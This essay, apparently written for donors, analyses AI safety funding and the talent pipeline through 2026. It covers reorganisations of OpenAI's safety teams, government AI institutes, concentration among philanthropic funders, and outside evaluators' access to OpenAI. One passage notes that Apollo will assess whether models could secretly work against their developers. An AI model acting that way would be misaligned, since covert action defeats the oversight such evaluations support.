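In mid-2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to research how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. TNW quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI said it was spreading the remaining staff across its research teams. OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. That team had studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI, and its members moved to other teams.

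A third team, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, closed in February 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company transferred the team's seven employees and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the staff had moved to similar work, but did not say where. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor, but by OpenAI's description it was not a research team, so the field probably lost little research when it closed.

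The next reorganisation is harder to judge. In July 2026, as its head of safety systems left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denies this, and says in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. But neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that specialists in separate groups now do the work. This could put the people who raise warnings closer to the engineers who can act on them, but it could also leave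 nobody looking at all the risks together.

Most people in these teams who wanted to stay at OpenAI seem to have kept a job there. If a donor had trained one of them, the donor's entry effect might well have survived the reorganisation. The direction effect is more fragile, because a manager can give a researcher a new topic at short notice, and outsiders may never hear about it.

OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and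 denies that it fires people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, other staff may now be more careful about talking to outside groups. That would be bad for MATS, which needs company researchers to volunteer as mentors.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI also put more effort into safety that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company says it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, tightened security and extended its monitoring of models during training and testing. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI's earlier promise to Superalignment was for a similar share, but of the whole company's computing power, and was meant for research.

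OpenAI said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no staff numbers. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Concern about a model's capabilities is a somewhat more reassuring motive than public embarrassment, because embarrassment fades and the models keep getting more capable.

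Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. That is more than the 119 full-time safety staff Glass.ai had counted there in March. But the effort began in April, before the summer's incidents, and was temporary. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some tests and training while it improved its controls, but did not say how many staff it moved.

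Companies can put more people on an urgent problem in a month than MATS trains in a summer, but they can also move those people off it. The 150 people who worked on securing Anthropic's own systems were experienced engineers, and few of them are likely to have become safety researchers as a result.

None of this shows that the companies will stop training newcomers. OpenAI opened its fellowship in the same year it closed Mission Alignment, and Anthropic has kept expanding its own. But both programmes are young, and neither has yet been through a fall in its company's revenue or a change of management.

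### Changes of mandate in government

Both leading government institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

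The American institute began under President Biden, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also serves as the industry's main contact in government, assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies.

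The new names were a poor guide to later budgets. Britain's institute has £66 million a year and has been promised more, while the American centre has about $10 million. The British institute also launched the Alignment Project five months after it dropped "safety" from its name. Someone who had joined to study bias would have had to change topic or leave, but more government money was available for alignment research than before.

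How much is a donor's programme worth as insurance against changes like these? In the earlier illustrative model, a fellowship place that didn't improve the participant's work was worth 0.40 before employer programmes grew and 0.12 afterwards. If there is a probability q that the employers withdraw, the expected value of the place is

0.12 + 0.28q

With q at 0.2, the place is worth about 0.18. The risk of withdrawal raises its value by nearly half, but the place is still worth less than half of what it was when donors were the only funders. A foundation could also get much of the insurance by funding a smaller fellowship, as long as the fellowship kept the organisers and mentors who could expand it again.

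### A few large donors

Philanthropic funders have also let grantees down. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange. It aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and AI safety was one of its main interests. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy couldn't easily fill the gap, because a sharp fall in Meta's share price that year had shrunk the fortune behind it. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area while it decided how much to raise its standards.

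Today's funding is also highly concentrated. The table lists the five largest funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, ordered by what they expect to give in 2026. Many of the figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors | $60 million | $350 million |
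| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Smaller funders add a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving therefore provided nearly three-quarters of the listed money in 2025 and should provide about 56% in 2026. This fall is encouraging but uncertain, partly because the Longview figure comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The bulletin's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving also leaves out grants it didn't publish, so its share that year was probably higher and its growth since then smaller.

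If Coefficient Giving disappeared, the other funders on the list would still expect to give about $780 million in 2026, more than the whole list gave in 2025. But they might not rescue the programmes it had funded, because they have their own priorities. Organisations that lost their main funder would also all apply to the same few people at once, as happened in 2022.

The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Moskovitz, Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Some may have sold shares since, but if they still hold large stakes, a crash in AI shares would reduce their giving just as Anthropic was looking for spending to cut, including its fellowship. Having several funders offers much less protection if their investments are similar.

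### Donations from AI companies and their staff

Much of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and holds 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on AI "resilience". The $250 million expected for 2026 covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part is likely to pay for AI safety research or training.

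Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. Four weeks later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion. The founders had not pledged any more in between, but the value of the pledge depends on the share price. As the second title suggests, they can also revoke it.

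One per cent of $112 billion would still be more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations at up to three to one. But nobody has promised any particular share to AI safety. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has mentioned disease research and sharing AI's prosperity more widely, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

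Some of these donations will be more independent than others. If an Anthropic engineer gives $27,000 to MATS and has no say in who gets the place, MATS is as independent as it was before. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it will own outright. If that fund chose a fellowship's participants and topics, the fellowship would be an employer programme, even if people called the money charitable.

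A donor's financial interests can affect what gets funded even if nobody gives any instructions. Someone with most of her savings in Anthropic shares may be happy to fund research on model behaviour but hesitate to fund an investigator whose report could delay a product. She may fund the investigator anyway, since many Anthropic staff care a great deal about safety. Critics of the company would still have more secure funding if some of their funders owned no shares in it.

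### Work no employer trains people for

The clearest loss would be outside scrutiny of companies. A company benefits from finding its own mistakes, but it has less reason to train people who will publish them. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine parts of its work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to political pressure. The agreements also help OpenAI meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord in which AI companies accepted independent assessments.

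The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and can't tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally. METR will concentrate on misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower task than the one it proposed.

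Thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. These limits are serious because an outsider who must negotiate access to each document may never learn which ones to ask for.

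Companies may also pay for assessments, and governments test some models. As companies accept more assessments, they will need more assessors, which makes training assessors more valuable. But an assessor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to accept narrow terms. Donors can pay the staff of a group that is prepared to refuse such terms, or that wants to study a company without an invitation.

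Policy advice has a similar problem. Companies can hire people to write about regulation and ministries can hire people to draft it, but neither has much reason to train someone to tell a parliamentary committee that both are wrong. Universities pay for some of this work, but it often needs to be quicker and more practical than an academic paper. Anthropic's new fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, which wouldn't rule out policy research but does exclude one way of turning advice into law.

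Investors will fund new organisations that have something to sell. Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside models, reportedly turned down interest from OpenAI in buying it for more than $5 billion. Investors are unlikely to back a public scorecard of AI companies or the campaign for a treaty on verification, so the founders of such groups need a donor, often before they can show any results. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation, and a company that runs a fellowship in the hope of hiring its fellows has little reason to encourage this.

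Recruitment is hardest to replace in countries without a frontier company or a large government institute. The AI Security Institute can bring a Nigerian or Brazilian researcher to London, but it doesn't run a course in Lagos or São Paulo. The Alignment Project funds teams abroad but not individuals. Universities in these countries could take over some of the training if they had supervisors. Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million in 2026 for work on AI in poorer countries, including field-building, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That money is for health and wellbeing, so a local course in AI safety would probably need a different grant.

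### What funders are paying for now

Coefficient Giving still funds training. It offers *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which cover bringing in new people, including those from outside computer science, according to the terms copied in Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant*. In January 2025, under its old name, it recommended £845,790 for ARENA, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Its staff now also train people in grantmaking, a job no frontier company offers. In one MATS stream, described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows learn by assessing proposals and pitching neglected projects to people who might take them on.

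However, it has changed how it looks for projects. It closed a call for proposals on AI governance in January 2026, although it expected to spend more on the subject that year. According to a copy of the notice on Granted AI, it wanted more of its staff to look for gaps themselves. A recruitment post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder and help start the organisation. They do this more as they come to expect powerful AI sooner, because nobody has sent good applications for many of the most important gaps.

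This takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications. The post says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers the money usually goes unspent for another year. One commenter, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The commenter could name five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that could each use another $10 million, and said the fund's temporary evaluators find such opportunities within a month or two.

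Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap. The organisation may want money from other donors so that it depends less on one, or its next project may do some good but less than Coefficient Giving requires. In other cases, nobody at Coefficient Giving has had time to look. The first reason should interest smaller donors, because if they leave, a programme that deliberately limits how much it takes from Coefficient Giving will lose more than one would expect from their share of the field's money.

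Other funders have different priorities. Tallinn's for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which policy groups are better placed to work on than training programmes. BlueDot now makes small grants to people and new projects and hopes to reach $4 million this year. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, plans to give $20 million and run four rounds a year.

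The case for spending less on training depends partly on the job market. If hundreds of good people already apply for each role, as Nick argued, a donor should fund another role rather than train another applicant. Few technical courses produce chiefs of staff, so hiring managers who can't find one may need the money to offer a higher salary. These arguments are convincing for programmes whose graduates mostly compete for oversubscribed roles, but weaker for courses that produce the research managers and policy specialists employers can't find.

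Moving funding out of training would also free relatively little money. Stipends and computing for 120 MATS fellows cost about $3.2 million. Even if housing and staff tripled that, one programme would cost about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. If some of that budget will go unspent for lack of grantmakers, cutting MATS might not lead to any extra research grants. Mentors' time and founders' attention are scarcer than money, so freeing them is a better reason to close a weak fellowship.

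### Whether new recruits will be ready in time

According to the same recruitment post, many frontier company employees expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, someone who starts an introductory course today may become useful only shortly before AI systems can do the job better. A donor who believes this should fund more work now by people who already have the skills.

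The value of training a recruit depends on how soon AI takes over her work. Suppose she takes one year to become productive and AI takes over after T years, leaving her T − 1 useful years. She has one useful year if T is 2 and nine if T is 10. A donor who thinks both cases equally likely should expect five useful years, 56% of what he would expect if he were sure of the longer period. Training therefore keeps much of its value even if there is a serious chance that AI takes over the work within two years. The donor should discount that value more if most of the danger comes early, because the extra years would then matter less.

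Short timelines can also make a fast programme more valuable to people who would have entered the field anyway. If someone needs 18 months to become useful by studying on their own, and a fellowship cuts that to 12, the fellowship doubles the useful time of a person with two years left, from six months to a year. For a person with ten years left, it adds only 6%. Kidd's description of MATS as a way to speed up careers fits this case, although MATS has not yet shown that it saves participants six months.

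Coefficient Giving's hiring suggests that some people can learn the work quickly. Replying to a comment on the recruitment post, its author said that several grantmakers had come straight from university or graduate school and handled large sums within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all of them had been to Harvard or Oxford, so they may not be typical recruits. Experienced people should be quicker still. A civil servant who knows how a bill becomes law might need only a short course on AI before advising on AI legislation, while a student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2026 won't finish until 2031.
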